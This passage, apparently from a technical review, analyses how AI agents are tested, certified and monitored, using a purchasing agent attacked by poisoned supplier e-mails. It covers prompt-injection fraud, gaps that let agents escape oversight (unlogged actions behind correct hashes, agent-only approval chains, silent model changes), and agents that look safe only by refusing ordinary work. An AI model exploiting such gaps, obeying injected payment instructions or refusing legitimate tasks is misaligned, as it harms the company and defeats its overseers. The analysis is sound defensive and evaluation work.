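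Nine models are too few to show that the quantities are unrelated, although the 2026 paper treats both statistically non-significant results as evidence of this. With nine models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be significant in the usual test, and with seven, the number in the behavioural alignment study, it has to exceed 0.75. The interval for model size is compatible with no relationship and also with a strong one in either direction. Baxi concedes in the 2025 paper that the result is consistent with independence but does not prove it. The 81 experiments are probably weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they too come from only nine models and results from the same model are likely to resemble each other.

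The case for gates doesn't depend on this claim. If a company loses $2 million to a fraudster, its agent's success at following formatting rules doesn't reduce the loss, whether or not agents that follow formatting rules also tend to resist fraud. The correlation only affects how often the choice between the minimum and the mean matters. If scores on the dimensions rise and fall together, the two methods will usually give the same tier.

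### The cost of several gates

Requiring an agent to pass several gates can fail more qualified agents than the error rate at each gate suggests. If a qualified agent has a 90 percent chance of passing each gate and the measurement errors are independent, it passes all three gates 73 percent of the time, and all ten gates 35 percent of the time. If the errors always occur together, it passes all the gates 90 percent of the time.

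An average has the opposite problem. Suppose the cut-off is 0.70, and auditor A measures each of three dimensions with a standard error of 0.05. For two agents, the chances of passing are:

| True scores | All three gates | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74, 0.74, 0.74 | 49% | 92% |
| 0.66, 0.80, 0.80 | 20% | 97% |

The agent that meets the minimum on every dimension fails at least one of the three gates about half the time, while the agent that misses one minimum almost always passes when judged by its mean score. More precise measurement would make the second agent even more likely to pass on the mean, but running more episodes does help with the gates. To give a good agent a 90 percent chance of passing all three, A needs to run enough episodes for the agent to have about a 96.5 percent chance of passing each one.

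A does not have to make each gate stricter to keep false passes rare. An agent that truly misses one minimum can pass only by getting through that gate by luck, and the gate's 95 percent confidence bound limits that chance to 5 percent, however many other gates there are. A would need to divide the 5 percent among the gates only if buyers wanted to rely on all the bounds at once.

It makes sense to put gates only where a failure would be unacceptable, and to average the rest. The purchasing agent could have one gate for paying the wrong account and another for leaking bank details, and its average could cover everything else, from delivery times to the politeness of its e-mails.

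### AgentStripes

*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, October 2026) combines gates with an average. It assesses how a particular release of an agent is built, not how well the agent does its job, and places the release on one of eight levels, from zero to seven stripes.

Three judge models read selected files and rate 40 capabilities, such as whether every run has a limit on steps, time or spending, from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong). The median rating for each capability counts for half its value if it rests on documentation, 70 percent if it usually rests on code, and up to 100 percent if it rests on tests. The average of these discounted ratings, weighted by severity, gives a score out of 100, and every 12.5 points is worth one stripe.

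Three gates can then take stripes away:

- The basics gate holds a release at zero stripes if its purpose is undocumented, nobody could run it from the instructions, its tools lack descriptions, or its published code contains live credentials.
- The safety gate holds it at one stripe unless six safeguards rate at least 2. The agent must separate untrusted input from instructions, control consequential actions, limit its runs, report failures, protect secrets, and isolate any code it executes.
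- The demonstration gate holds it at two stripes until someone has shown the safety behaviours in actual runs.

| Stripes | Level | Minimum score | New requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not demonstrated | 0 | None |
| 1 | Assessable | 12.5 | Basics gate |
| 2 | Safeguarded as built | 25 | Safety gate |
| 3 | Demonstrated | 37.5 | Safety behaviours shown in the developer's runs |
| 4 | Demonstrated, broad | 50 | Higher score only |
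| 5 | Reproducible | 62.5 | Shown in a suite anyone can rerun, or in the assessor's sandbox |
| 6 | Reproducible, broad | 75 | Higher score only |
| 7 | Independently tested | 87.5 | Shown in tests independent of developer and assessor |

Suppose the purchasing agent scores 52, which is worth four stripes. If the assessors only read its code, the demonstration gate cuts that to two. If the approval step for payments exists but the vendor ships it switched off, the safety gate cuts it to one. If the judges never see the file that contains the approval step, the level is undetermined, and the report gives one stripe with a range of one to two.

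Naik and colleagues tried the method on 30 public Python repositories that contain agents. They read code and documentation but ran nothing, so no release could get more than two stripes. Seventeen releases received one stripe and one received two. The other 12 were undetermined, nine between zero and one stripe and three between one and two. These 12 results reflect the procedure more than the agents. The judges saw a median of 11 files per repository, while the folders under assessment held a median of more than 130. Whenever a gate rating was missing, the judges had named material that was in the release but not among the files they saw.

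More than half of the 30 releases had scores worth three stripes or more, but the gates decided almost every final level. The safety gate set the level for 20 releases, the basics gate for eight, and the demonstration gate and the score for one each. In 2,000 recalculations with randomly altered weights, evidence discounts and stripe widths, the final level changed for at most one release each time. Lowering the safety gate's required rating from 2 to 1 changed the level of 13 releases.

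This makes the choice of gate thresholds more important than the choice of weights. So far the researchers have set the thresholds only by judgement, and nobody has compared them with actual harm. The researchers also changed the rule for missing gate ratings after seeing the first results. Under the earlier rules, no release had zero stripes, 26 had one and four had two. Under the final rules, with undetermined levels counted at their lower end, nine had zero, 20 had one and one had two.

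Some gates are also easier to pass than they sound. Of the 22 releases that passed the basics gate, 20 relied on documentation alone for at least one capability. A release can rate 2 for separating untrusted input just by marking outside text as data, although a model may still follow instructions in that text. A planned revision lowers that rating to 1. Other gates may be too strict for some purposes. Six of the seven frameworks (toolkits for building agents) in the sample failed the safety gate, three of them only because a safeguard they include, such as human approval, is off by default.

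Naik and colleagues warn that a level is not a certification and that nobody should use one to accept an agent for deployment. Repeated judging supports this warning, since levels mostly stayed the same when judges saw the same files again but not when they saw different ones.

### Agents near a cut-off

As with a pass mark, an agent whose true score lies exactly on a cut-off has an even chance of landing on either side, so two equally careful tests will disagree about its tier half the time. Baxi defends sharp tiers, arguing that an agent either may sign a contract or may not, and that a "73%-authorized agent" means nothing in practice. That holds for signing contracts, but a spending limit can be any amount. Suppose tier 2 starts at a score of 0.5 with a $500 limit, and tier 3 starts at 0.7 with a $5,000 limit. An error that lowers an agent's score from 0.70 to 0.69 then cuts its limit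 by $4,500. If the company raised the limit evenly between the two cut-offs, the same error would cut it by $225.

Sharp tiers also distort what vendors work on. Under the gate function, only improving the weakest dimension can raise an agent's tier, which Baxi sees as an advantage because it directs effort to the worst problem. But the tier rises only when that dimension reaches the next cut-off. In the earlier example, raising behavioural alignment from 0.55 to 0.68 leaves the tier unchanged, though that might be the largest safety improvement the vendor could make. Raising it from 0.68 to 0.70 then moves the agent up a whole tier.

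If A must use sharp tiers, A can extend the "undecided" verdict to them by assigning the highest tier whose cut-off the lower confidence bound reaches and reporting the range of possible tiers. For a score of 0.74 with a standard error of 0.05, the 95 percent lower bound is 0.66 and the upper bound is 0.82, so the agent gets tier 2, possibly 3, on that dimension. At a retest, A can keep the agent in its current tier unless the new results clearly place it in another. Otherwise, an agent near a cut-off would gain and lose permissions because of measurement error alone.

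### How many tiers a test can support

More tiers are useful only if the test can tell them apart. If the agents' true scores are spread evenly over the scale and the measurement errors follow a bell curve, the share that ends up in the wrong tier is roughly

0.8 × standard error / width of a tier

as long as the standard error is well below the width. With a standard error of 0.05 and tiers 0.2 wide, about one agent in five gets the wrong tier on a single dimension. Doubling the number of tiers would raise that to about two in five. To bring it back down, A would need four times as many independent tasks.

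The number of test episodes limits how low a failure rate an auditor can certify. Suppose a company wants tiers at true failure rates of 5, 1 and 0.1 percent, and A runs 300 independent episodes. An agent with no failures qualifies for the 1 percent tier, and an agent with one to eight failures qualifies for the 5 percent tier. A 300-episode test cannot support the 0.1 percent tier, which takes 2,995 episodes without a failure.

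The cut-offs also have to match the published labels. Baxi's 2025 paper calls models "Robust" if their index of comprehension is above 0.60, "Brittle" if it is 0.30 or less, and "Competent" in between. Six of the nine models in its results are labelled one step lower than these cut-offs imply. GPT-5, for example, scores 0.534 but is labelled Brittle instead of Competent.

The index has a stranger property. Its formula divides by a term that includes the model's factual accuracy in answers that are otherwise incoherent, because Baxi wants to penalise models whose accuracy and coherence come apart. GPT-5's accuracy in such answers was 0.982. If it had been 0.831, like that of the top-ranked model, GPT-5's index would have risen to 0.605 and crossed the cut-off for Robust. A vendor could thus reach the top tier by making its model less accurate. (The 2026 gate function uses a different formula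 for the same dimension.)

### Certificates that limit autonomy

All these schemes reward good results with more freedom. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose a certificate that instead states the most independence an agent may have. They define five levels by the role that remains for the user:

| Level | User's role | The purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
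| 1 | Operator | A clerk does the buying, and the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Clerk and agent divide the work, and the clerk can take over any step |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and buys, but asks the clerk for advice and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or needs consent, such as for a large payment |
| 5 | Observer | The agent buys on its own, and the clerk can only read the log or switch it off |

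The autonomy level is a design choice, separate from the agent's capability and tools. A vendor can make a very capable agent ask for approval before placing each order, or let a simple agent that only adds up invoices run unattended. To get a certificate, the vendor gives an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a set of evidence that the agent operates at the stated level and no higher. The certificate covers only the model, prompts, tools and environment that the vendor submitted.

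To find an agent's level, Feng and colleagues suggest first running it on a set of tasks without help. If its success rate reaches a chosen threshold, it is at level 5. If not, the testers give approvals in the next round, then advice, and so on until it succeeds. This procedure does not distinguish restraint from incompetence. An agent that pays invoices without asking anyone, and often pays the wrong ones, would fail the first round and succeed only with a lot of help. It would get a low level, but it should not hold a certificate of limited autonomy, because it acts without asking.

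To support an upper limit, an auditor would have to count how often the agent acts without the required approval. By the zero-failure rule, 299 independent episodes without an unapproved payment would be enough for a 1 percent limit. It would be better if the ordering system blocked any payment that lacks a clerk's approval, because the auditor could then check the block directly. However, Feng and colleagues point out that bored users approve whatever appears on the screen, which a block would not prevent. If a clerk does this, the agent operates at level 5 instead of level 4, even though its software is the same.

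### When a higher tier means more danger

Developers of the largest models also sort them into tiers, but their higher tiers require more safeguards instead of granting more permission, because the tests measure a model's ability to do harm. Anthropic's October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, which Feng and colleagues discuss, associated even low-level autonomous capabilities with significantly higher risk. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for each type of dangerous capability. A model that reaches "High" needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

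These schemes don't average scores either, since one dangerous capability is enough to trigger safeguards, however weak the model is at everything else. The highest score sets the level, whereas Baxi's gate function uses the lowest. A buyer who sees "level 4" on a certificate therefore has to know whether it is a danger level or a permission tier. If a new model makes the purchasing agent better at breaking into payment systems, its danger level should rise, but its permission tier should stay the same until someone has tested how safely it behaves.

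Feng and colleagues criticise thresholds that depend on whether an agent can complete a task, such as earning its own revenue, entirely on its own. Suppose one agent manages this alone and another needs a user to click "approve". A pass/fail test puts them on different sides of the threshold, but the risk is nearly the same because the click is so easy to get. A developer could identify such cases by testing the agent with small amounts of human help and recording how much it needed.

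### Delegation between tiers

A purchasing agent may delegate parts of its work to other agents, such as one that reads catalogues and another that arranges delivery. Under Baxi's rules, an agent may delegate a task only if the other agent itself holds the required tier. The delegating agent remains liable for any violations, and the system records the delegation in its audit trail. A chain of agents has the tier of its lowest-tier member, so agents in tiers 3, 3 and 1 can together perform only tier 1 tasks.

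How well this works depends on what counts as one task. Suppose an agent in tier 1 reads the supplier's e-mail and passes on the bank details, and the purchasing agent in tier 3 makes the payment. If reading and paying are separate tasks, both agents stay within their tiers, yet an attacker who fools the first agent gets the money. The company could count every agent whose output the payment relies on as part of the payment task, which would reduce the payment to tier 1. Alternatively, the purchasing agent could check the details against the supplier register instead of trusting the first agent.

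The minimum also does not reflect the length of the chain. If three agents each fail in 1 percent of episodes, independently, and any one failure ruins the order, the chain fails in almost 3 percent. Three agents that each meet a 1 percent limit can therefore form a system that exceeds it, so the auditor has to test the whole chain.

An autonomy level also doesn't guarantee human oversight, because Feng and colleagues count other agents as possible users. They expect mixed teams to work best, since agents that are all at level 1 would wait for someone to give them work, and agents that are all at level 5 would be hard to steer. In a mixed team, a level 4 purchasing agent may get its approvals from a level 5 agent that consults nobody. Both could hold accurate certificates while no person approves any payment, so a company that relies on level 4 for human control should require the certificate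 to specify a human approver.

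## What the certificate must state and when it lapses

The version of the purchasing agent that failed six of 200 episodes would not get a certificate, because A could not tell whether it met the limit. Suppose the vendor adds a safeguard, and A tests the new version on 473 different poisoned e-mails, once each, against a limit of 1 percent. The agent pays the attacker once, which is just good enough to pass. The certificate could fit on one page:

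| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | Purchasing agent 2.1, with the exact model version |
| Harness and tools | Ordering software 5.3, e-mail reader 1.8, payment tool 3.2 |
| Permissions | Reads supplier e-mail, places orders, pays up to $500 per order without approval |
| Configuration digest | Hash of the attached settings file |
| Test suite | Supplier fraud suite 2.0, with the mix of attacks attached |
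| Result | 473 attacked episodes, 1 payment to the attacker |
| Upper confidence bound | 1.0% at 95% confidence |
| Decision rule | Pass if the bound is at most 1%, fixed before the test |
| Attack success rate | 0.2% (90% interval 0.01–1.0%) |
| Ordinary orders | 430 of 473 correct, or 91% (90% interval 88–93%) |
| Tier | 2 |
| Not covered | Dishonest staff, frauds spread over several e-mails, e-mail in languages other than English |
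| Issued and expires | 5 October 2026 and 3 January 2027, or on any change to the settings file |
| After it lapses | A clerk approves every order |

The counts of episodes and failures let readers apply their own standards. A customer with a limit of 0.1 percent can see that 473 episodes are far too few. The decision rule shows that A did not pick the limit after seeing the result. The rate for ordinary orders lets readers check that the agent isn't safe only because it refuses to buy anything. The interval is set at 90 percent because its upper end then equals the 95 percent upper bound, so the page gives only one figure for the worst plausible rate.

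### A claim about a rate

deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, defines a certificate in similar terms. It claims that a fixed configuration fails less often than a stated limit, over a declared mix of situations, at a stated confidence and for a stated number of tasks. It also names a fallback that takes over if monitoring raises an alarm, the configuration changes or the period ends.

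The certificate should state the mix of easy and hard attacks, because a larger share of easy ones lowers the failure rate without making the agent safer. The company that declares the mix has a reason to choose an easy one, so deVadoss proposes a penalty that grows with the gap between the declared mix and the real traffic. In a simulation of 500 deployments, those over the limit got a certificate 46 percent of the time without a penalty and 0.2 percent of the time with a heavy one.

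An overall rate can also hide a small group of cases in which the system fails more often. In deVadoss's example, 1 percent of cases fail 15 percent of the time and the rest fail 2 percent of the time. The system still passes a test with 400 episodes and a 5 percent limit 85 percent of the time. deVadoss calculates that an auditor who samples cases in proportion to traffic would need 31,200 episodes to certify the small group separately. Auditor A writes its own test e-mails, so it could run just the 312 episodes that the small group requires. It wrote no e-mails in other languages, so the certificate excludes them.

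Falling back to clerks can cost more than the failures it prevents. Suppose that after a change, the agent fails on 0.1 percent of orders and clerks fail on 0.02 percent, and that each failure costs $5,000. Switching to clerks saves $4 per order in expected losses. If a clerk's approval costs $6, the company loses $2 per order by switching, although a regulator who counts only failures would see an improvement. A company that could not survive one very large fraud might still switch.

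deVadoss contrasts this kind of certificate with conformity assessment for high-risk systems under the EU AI Act. There, the assessment takes place before the system goes on the market, a CE marking confirms it, and a substantial modification requires a new one. The Act also requires monitoring and incident reports afterwards. But according to deVadoss, it sets no confidence level, no expiry and no acceptable share of wrongly certified systems. The point about expiry goes too far, since Article 44 of the Act limits how long certificates from outside assessors remain valid. The other two differences matter more to a buyer, who cannot work out from a CE marking how often the system fails. deVadoss's own scheme is untested in practice. All the evidence for it comes from simulations without any language model.

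### Allow or escalate

Sokolov and colleagues designed their "uncertainty certificate" for software to read. It records the score and its interval, the model, the test sample, the method and random seed used to compute the interval, a date for recalibration, and a signature that reveals tampering.

In their worked example, an agent acting on someone's behalf passes through two checks. The first authorises the action beforehand, and the second compares the action with the authorisation afterwards. The checks score 0.937 and 0.862, and the product, 0.808, has a 95 percent interval from 0.768 to 0.847. If the policy requires 0.75, the whole interval is above the threshold and the system allows the action. If it requires 0.80, the threshold falls inside the interval and the system escalates the decision. The purchasing company could use the lower threshold for small repeat orders and the higher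 one for payments to new suppliers, so that a clerk sees only the payments to new suppliers.

The certificate also shows the interval calculated by treating the two checks as independent, which runs from 0.773 to 0.843. With a threshold of 0.77, using this narrower interval would allow an action that would be escalated under the correct one. The score of 0.808 is a composite for small statistical models that the researchers trained on simulated episodes, and it is not the probability that an action is safe. A company would therefore have no obvious way to choose between a threshold of 0.75 and one of 0.80.

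### What voids the certificate

A's result applies only to the version it tested. A newer model may follow instructions that the old one ignored. Adding a tool that opens attachments gives an attacker another place to hide text, and a new line in the prompt about paying invoices promptly could make the agent less careful with bank details. The provider may also change the model without renaming it or telling anyone, for example by adjusting a safety filter.

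A cryptographic digest, or hash, is a short string that a program computes from a file, and it can detect some of these changes. Changing a single character produces a different digest, and in practice nobody can construct another file with the same digest. A computes the settings file's digest at the time of the test. The ordering system recomputes it every morning and withdraws the agent's permissions if the two digests differ.

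| Change | Does the digest change? |
|---|---|
| The vendor switches to a newer model | Yes, if the file names an exact version and not just "latest" |
| The vendor adds a tool | Yes, if the file lists every tool |
| The vendor edits the prompt | Yes, if the file contains the full prompt |
| The provider alters the model behind the same name | No |
| The bank stops asking for confirmation | No |
| Fraudsters write better e-mails | No |

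A digest reveals changes only to what the file contains. *On-Chain Input Trust Boundaries for ERC-8004 Agents* (Merlini Ferrão, 2026) proposes a digest for agents on the Ethereum blockchain that covers the agent's identifier, the model's name, the provider, the data sources the agent reads, and the rules for calls from other agents. The digest leaves out the prompt, so a vendor could rewrite the agent's instructions without changing it. Merlini Ferrão also concedes that an agent can log the correct hashes while taking actions that it doesn't log.

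Baxi would hash the model's architecture and weights, the numbers that training produces. The hash would reveal an unannounced change to the weights, but not a change to a separate filter. Only someone who holds the weights can compute the hash, so a company that rents its model over the internet has to trust the hash the provider reports.

Correcting a spelling mistake in the prompt also changes the digest, and deVadoss would count any change to the digest as a substantial modification. This rule is strict, but the test is automated, and rerunning a few hundred episodes may take less time than arguing over which edits are harmless.

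To catch silent changes to the agent, the company can keep sending it test attacks. If the agent's failure rate jumped from 0.2 to 5 percent, 20 attacks a day would have a 95 percent chance of producing at least one failure within three days. An unchanged agent would still have about an 11 percent chance of failing at least once in that time, so one failure should lead to a full retest, not immediate withdrawal. Smaller changes take much longer to detect. In deVadoss's simulations, a monitor detected a rise from 2 to 20 percent every time, after 55 tasks on average, but detected a rise from 2 to 8 percent within 1,000 tasks in only 45 percent of cases.

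### How quickly a result goes out of date

Baxi lowers an agent's scores continuously after certification:

effective score = certified score × e^(−λt)

Here t is the time since certification and λ is the decay rate. The agent from the discussion of tiers had a weakest score of 0.55, against a cut-off of 0.5 for tier 2. With λ = 0.01 a day, that score falls below the cut-off after ln(0.55/0.5)/0.01, or about 9.5 days. A score of 0.51 would stay above the cut-off for about two days, and a perfect score for about 69.

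Baxi states that this decay is "initially slow" and then accelerates, so that recent certificates keep most of their value. But exponential decay is fastest at the start. The score of 0.55 loses 0.0055 on the first day and only 0.0020 a day after 100 days. With a curve such as e^(−(t/100)²), the decay would start slowly and accelerate for the first 71 days, as Baxi intends, and the agent would stay in tier 2 for 31 days.

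Lowering the score is also questionable because an unchanged agent doesn't get worse with age. The chance that something else has changed, such as the provider's model or the fraudsters' methods, does increase over time. If such changes happen at random, on average once every 100 days, the probability that none has happened by day t is e^(−0.01t), which is 90 percent after ten and a half days and 50 percent after 69. The exponential therefore makes more sense as the probability that the certificate still holds. The score can stay as A measured it, and the company can choose an expiry date by deciding what chance of an outdated certificate it will accept.

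Baxi gives no value for λ. An auditor could estimate it by retesting certified agents with current attacks. If 4 of 50 agents no longer met their limit after 90 days, λ would be −ln(46/50)/90, or about 0.0009 a day. A company that accepts a 10 percent chance of an outdated certificate would set the expiry at about 114 days. But with only 50 agents, the 95 percent interval for that period runs from about six weeks to more than a year. Auditors would have to pool their retests to narrow it much, and records of how often providers change their models would help. Until then, a 90-day period, as in the example certificate and in Sokolov and colleagues' worked example, is a convention.

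### Scheduled and random retests

AIUC-1's technical retests take place every quarter. A fixed schedule is efficient, but it lets a vendor prepare. Baxi therefore adds random spot-audits, and an agent that fails one drops to a lower tier at once. With about four tests a year, the time between a harmful change and the next test is:

| Schedule | Average wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| Every 90 days | 45 days | 90 days |
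| One random day in each 90-day period | 52.5 days | 180 days |
| The same chance every day | 90 days | No limit |

Testing at completely random times doubles the average wait between a change and the next test, because some gaps between tests are very long and a change is more likely to fall into a long gap. Testing on one random day per quarter adds only about a week to the wait, and the vendor still can't predict the date for most of the quarter.

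Baxi makes a spot-audit more likely the longer an agent has gone without one. The probability at each time step is 1 − e^(−μd), where d is the time since the last audit and μ is higher for higher tiers. With μ = 0.01 and one step a day, half the agents face an audit within about 12 days. With the same μ and one step an hour, half face one within two and a half days, so anyone who adopts the formula must also fix the length of a step.

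A retest could also use real orders. deVadoss suggests that the auditor secretly choose a random sample of upcoming tasks, publish an encrypted record of the choice so that nobody can alter it later, and grade the outcomes afterwards. This sample has the right mix of situations and reflects any silent change, but it would be a slow way to test for fraud. If one order in 200 involves an attack, A would need about 60,000 orders to see 299 attacks, which would take six months for an agent that handles 10,000 a month. Staging attacks among the real orders would be faster.

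Each new certification, like each extension of a test, gives a bad agent another chance to pass by luck. deVadoss simulated 24 certifications in a row, with 400 episodes each, for systems that were sometimes acceptable and sometimes exactly at the limit. The study compared three ways of setting the allowed error:

| Allowed error | Acceptable systems certified | Sequences with at least one false certificate |
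|---|---|---|
| 5% every time | 94% | 23% |
| Halved each time | 21% | 1% |
| Partly restored after each pass ("α-investing") | 92% | 34% |

deVadoss favours α-investing over a constant 5 percent because it comes with a proven limit on roughly the share of certificates that are false. In this simulation, however, the constant rule did better on both measures in the table and on that share as well (1.6 against 2.7 percent). Halving does badly mainly because the tests stay the same size. For a 1 percent limit, the tenth certificate would take 988 episodes without a failure, compared with 299 for a single test, which an automated test suite could manage if it had enough different tasks.

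### A number without a certificate

Some projects publish much less than one page. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed public registries on Ethereum through which agents from different companies could find and assess one another. In the validation registry, an agent's owner asks a validator to check the agent's work, and the validator answers with a number from 0 to 100. RNWY, a company that sells services related to the registries, dates their launch to January 29, 2026. The proposal was still a draft in April.

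In a later version of the Ethereum specification, 0 means failed, 100 means passed, and validators may use values in between for partial results. A link to the evidence and a tag for the type of check are optional. The registry stores the time of the last update but no expiry date. It also offers an average across validators, which can be meaningless when they measure different things. For example, A might post 97 for the original purchasing agent, the percentage of episodes in which the agent resisted the attack, while B might post 85, the percentage of tasks without a failure.

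A third validator might follow *ERC-8126* (Cronian and Johnson, 2026), a finished standard for checking agents. Validators may post its results to the same registry, but its scale is reversed, with 0 for the lowest risk and 100 for the highest. If this validator considers the agent very safe and posts a 5, the average of the three numbers is 62.

The ERC-8126 score is the mean of up to five checks, which cover the agent's token contract, image, contract code, web address and wallet. None of them tests whether the agent obeys instructions in an e-mail. An agent with four scores of 0 and one of 100 gets a mean of 20 and the label "Low Risk", although the standard's advice for a score of 100 is to avoid the agent.

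A participant in the discussion of *ERC-8294*, a draft extension to the registry, has pointed out part of the problem, which is that a client has no standard way to tell whether a validator reran the work, attested to it or merely judged it. The participant proposes a field for this. So far the damage is probably limited, because few people use the registries. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* found that about 95 percent of some 34,000 registered agents had no clients. Auditor A could use the optional fields to attach the one-page certificate and its hash to a score of 100, and advise buyers to ignore the average.

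## Comparing auditors who run the same tests

Suppose A and B test the same version of the purchasing agent in the same way, with the same suite, harness and judge, and the same 1 percent limit on the failure rate. Each runs 300 episodes and certifies the agent only if it sees no failures. The agent's true failure rate is 0.5 percent, so it deserves a certificate. Each auditor has a 22.2 percent chance of seeing no failures, so the chance that exactly one of them certifies the agent is 2 × 0.222 × 0.778, or about 35 percent. In that case, the auditors reach opposite results even though neither made a mistake.

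| True failure rate | Both pass the agent | Opposite verdicts | Neither passes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 55% | 38% | 7% |
| 0.23% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 35% | 60% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 9% | 90% |
| 2% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 99.5% |

Two auditors who run the same tests are most likely to reach opposite verdicts when the agent has an even chance of passing, and they rarely do so when it is well over the limit. Opposite verdicts are therefore some evidence that the agent is not far over the limit.

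Two auditors' scores can agree even when their verdicts differ. If A sees no failures and B sees two, their 95 percent intervals for the failure rate are 0 to 1.2 percent and 0.1 to 2.4 percent, so most of A's interval lies inside B's. If both auditors face the same failure rate, a split as uneven as two to none happens about half the time. Chance becomes a poor explanation only when one auditor sees six failures and the other none, which happens about 3 percent of the time. Pass/fail verdicts don't reflect this because a single failure turns a pass into a fail. The "undecided" verdict helps because A would then report a pass and B would report "undecided". For this agent, one auditor would report a pass and the other an outright fail in fewer than one pair of tests in a thousand.

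Auditors who follow the same protocol can also pool their episodes. With one failure in 600 episodes, the upper bound is 0.79 percent and the agent passes. With two, it is 1.05 percent and the agent narrowly fails. A and B have to agree to pool beforehand, because pooling only after a disappointing result is another way of extending a test until the agent passes.

### Repeatability and reproducibility

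ISO 5725, the international standard on the accuracy of measurement methods, distinguishes two kinds of agreement. Repeatability is how closely results agree when the same auditor repeats the same test on the same agent within a short time. Reproducibility is how closely they agree when different auditors run the same test, each with its own staff and equipment. The variances are related by

σ_R² = σ_L² + σ_r²

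where σ_r is the standard deviation of one auditor's repeated results, σ_L is the standard deviation of the auditors' long-run averages, and σ_R describes single results from different auditors. Two results should differ by more than 2.8 of the relevant standard deviations only about once in 20 comparisons.

Suppose the purchasing agent fails 3 percent of the time, the episodes are independent, and the auditors' long-run averages have a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. With 200 episodes per test, two results from the same auditor should rarely differ by more than 3.4 points, and two from different auditors should rarely differ by more than 5.4. With 2,000 episodes, the limit for the same auditor drops to 1.1 points, but the limit for different auditors drops only to 4.3, because more episodes don't reduce the differences between the auditors' long-run averages.

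To bring them closer, someone has to find out where σ_L comes from. If a study tests several agents and varies the apparatus, its scores have roughly this variance:

σ²_total = σ²_agent + σ²_prober + σ²_judge + σ²_harness + σ²_rerun + interactions

The test is meant to measure the agent's share. An interaction occurs when part of the apparatus affects some agents more than others, as when a judge grades one agent more harshly than another.

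### Changing the prober and the judge

Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, measured several of these components in May 2026. They built SimpleAudit, a program for comparing the safety of language models where no labelled benchmark exists, for example when a Norwegian public agency is choosing a model. A prober, which they call the auditor, writes the user's messages. The model under test answers for a limited number of turns, and a judge grades the transcript from 0 (the most severe failure) to 4. SimpleAudit rescales the average grade to a score out of 100.

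The main analysis used eight Norwegian scenarios and four sizes of one model, Qwen3.5. The researchers tested the three smaller sizes, each in its normal form and in an "abliterated" form with its refusal behaviour removed. Every prober and judge was at least as large as the model it tested. The researchers ran each combination ten times and had judges of different sizes grade the same conversations, to isolate the effect of changing the judge. With the largest Qwen model as prober and judge, a randomly chosen run of a normal model outscored a run of its abliterated version at least 98 percent of the time.

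They reported how much each factor mattered as a partial η²:

partial η² = SS_factor / (SS_factor + SS_error)

SS stands for sum of squares, a measure of variation. SS_factor is the variation that one factor explains, and SS_error is what remains after all the factors in the analysis. The value was 0.52 for the model under test, 0.28 for the prober and 0.25 for the judge. These add up to more than 1 because each value compares one factor with the unexplained remainder and ignores the other factors. If the remainder is 48 units, the model under test explains about 52 units, the prober 19 and the judge 16. Of the total of 135, that is 39 percent for the model under test, 14 for the prober and 12 for the judge, with 36 percent unexplained. These shares are approximate because the study did not test every combination equally. The model under test explained the most variation, but the prober and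 judge together explained about two thirds as much.

Gautam and colleagues conclude that scores stabilise by ten reruns. For normal models, a single run was typically 8.3 points from the average of all ten, while an average of nine runs was only 0.9 points away. This comparison overstates the stability, because the average of nine runs is always exactly nine times closer to the average of all ten than the left-out run is, and 8.3 divided by nine is 0.9. It would be more useful for B to know how far its own ten-run average is likely to be from A's. If single runs vary as much as the 8.3 points imply and follow a bell curve, the two averages would differ by about four points on average. Ten reruns are therefore enough to confirm a 20-point gap between two models, but not a five-point gap.

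Changing the judge affects the gaps between models' scores less than changing the prober does. Capable judges mostly disagreed by one step on the severity scale and rarely about whether a failure was critical. If one judge is stricter, two models that scored 80 and 70 might score 74 and 64, which preserves the ten-point gap. A stronger prober changes the conversation itself. When the researchers used GPT-5 as the prober, it drove even the normal models towards failure and the gaps between them nearly disappeared, as if the same two models now scored 22 and 20. A prober that is too weak also narrows the gaps, but with scores bunched near the top, because it doesn't press any model hard enough to reveal a weakness.

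The evidence for this contrast is the collapse of the gaps. The partial η² values don't support it, because the analysis behind them assumes that each prober and each judge has the same effect on every model, and such an effect would cancel out of any gap. Gautam and colleagues also did not measure how much of the judges' disagreement was a constant offset. They treat any change of prober or judge as creating a new instrument, whose scores are not directly comparable with the old ones.

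Judges that rank models in the same order can still disagree about which ones earn a certificate. A purchasing agent passes by staying under an absolute limit, and a stricter judge can put it over that limit without changing its rank. A judge can also rank models well while missing the failures that matter. Of the failures that GPT-5 graded as severe, the smallest judge in the study graded 44 percent as minor or as passes. The two largest Qwen judges did so for about 10 percent, and GPT-5 disagreed with its own grades in 4 percent of such cases.

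### Changing the harness

SimpleAudit tests conversations, so it has no harness to give an agent tools. Hu and colleagues tested the effect of the harness by running all 13 models on the same 100 SABER tasks in their own simple loop and in two published agent frameworks, LangGraph and Pi. On average, the harness made little difference. The mean rate of harmful violations was 70.5 percent in their loop, 67.8 percent in LangGraph and 68.0 percent in Pi, and the model rankings correlated at 0.83 to 0.89 between harnesses.

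An auditor certifies one agent, though, and individual results moved much more:

| Model | Own loop | LangGraph | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1% | 39.3% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.7% | 45.3% | 39.2% |
| Ling-flash-2.0 | 73.8% | 81.5% | 82.1% |

Some of this is sampling error, which is considerable with 100 tasks. Even so, a company that compared GPT-5.4's result from one auditor with Opus 4.6's from another could rank either model higher, depending on the harnesses the auditors used.

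The harness also affects how many runs count toward the violation rate. Hu and colleagues calculate this rate only over runs in which the model did something useful or harmful, excluding those in which it failed to make progress or refused unnecessarily. For DeepSeek-R1, they excluded 4 of 100 runs in their own loop and 50 of 100 in Pi. The model's violation rate hardly changed, from 79 to 80 percent, but harmful runs fell from 76 to 40 percent of all runs. Two auditors using different denominators would therefore draw opposite conclusions about whether the harness mattered.

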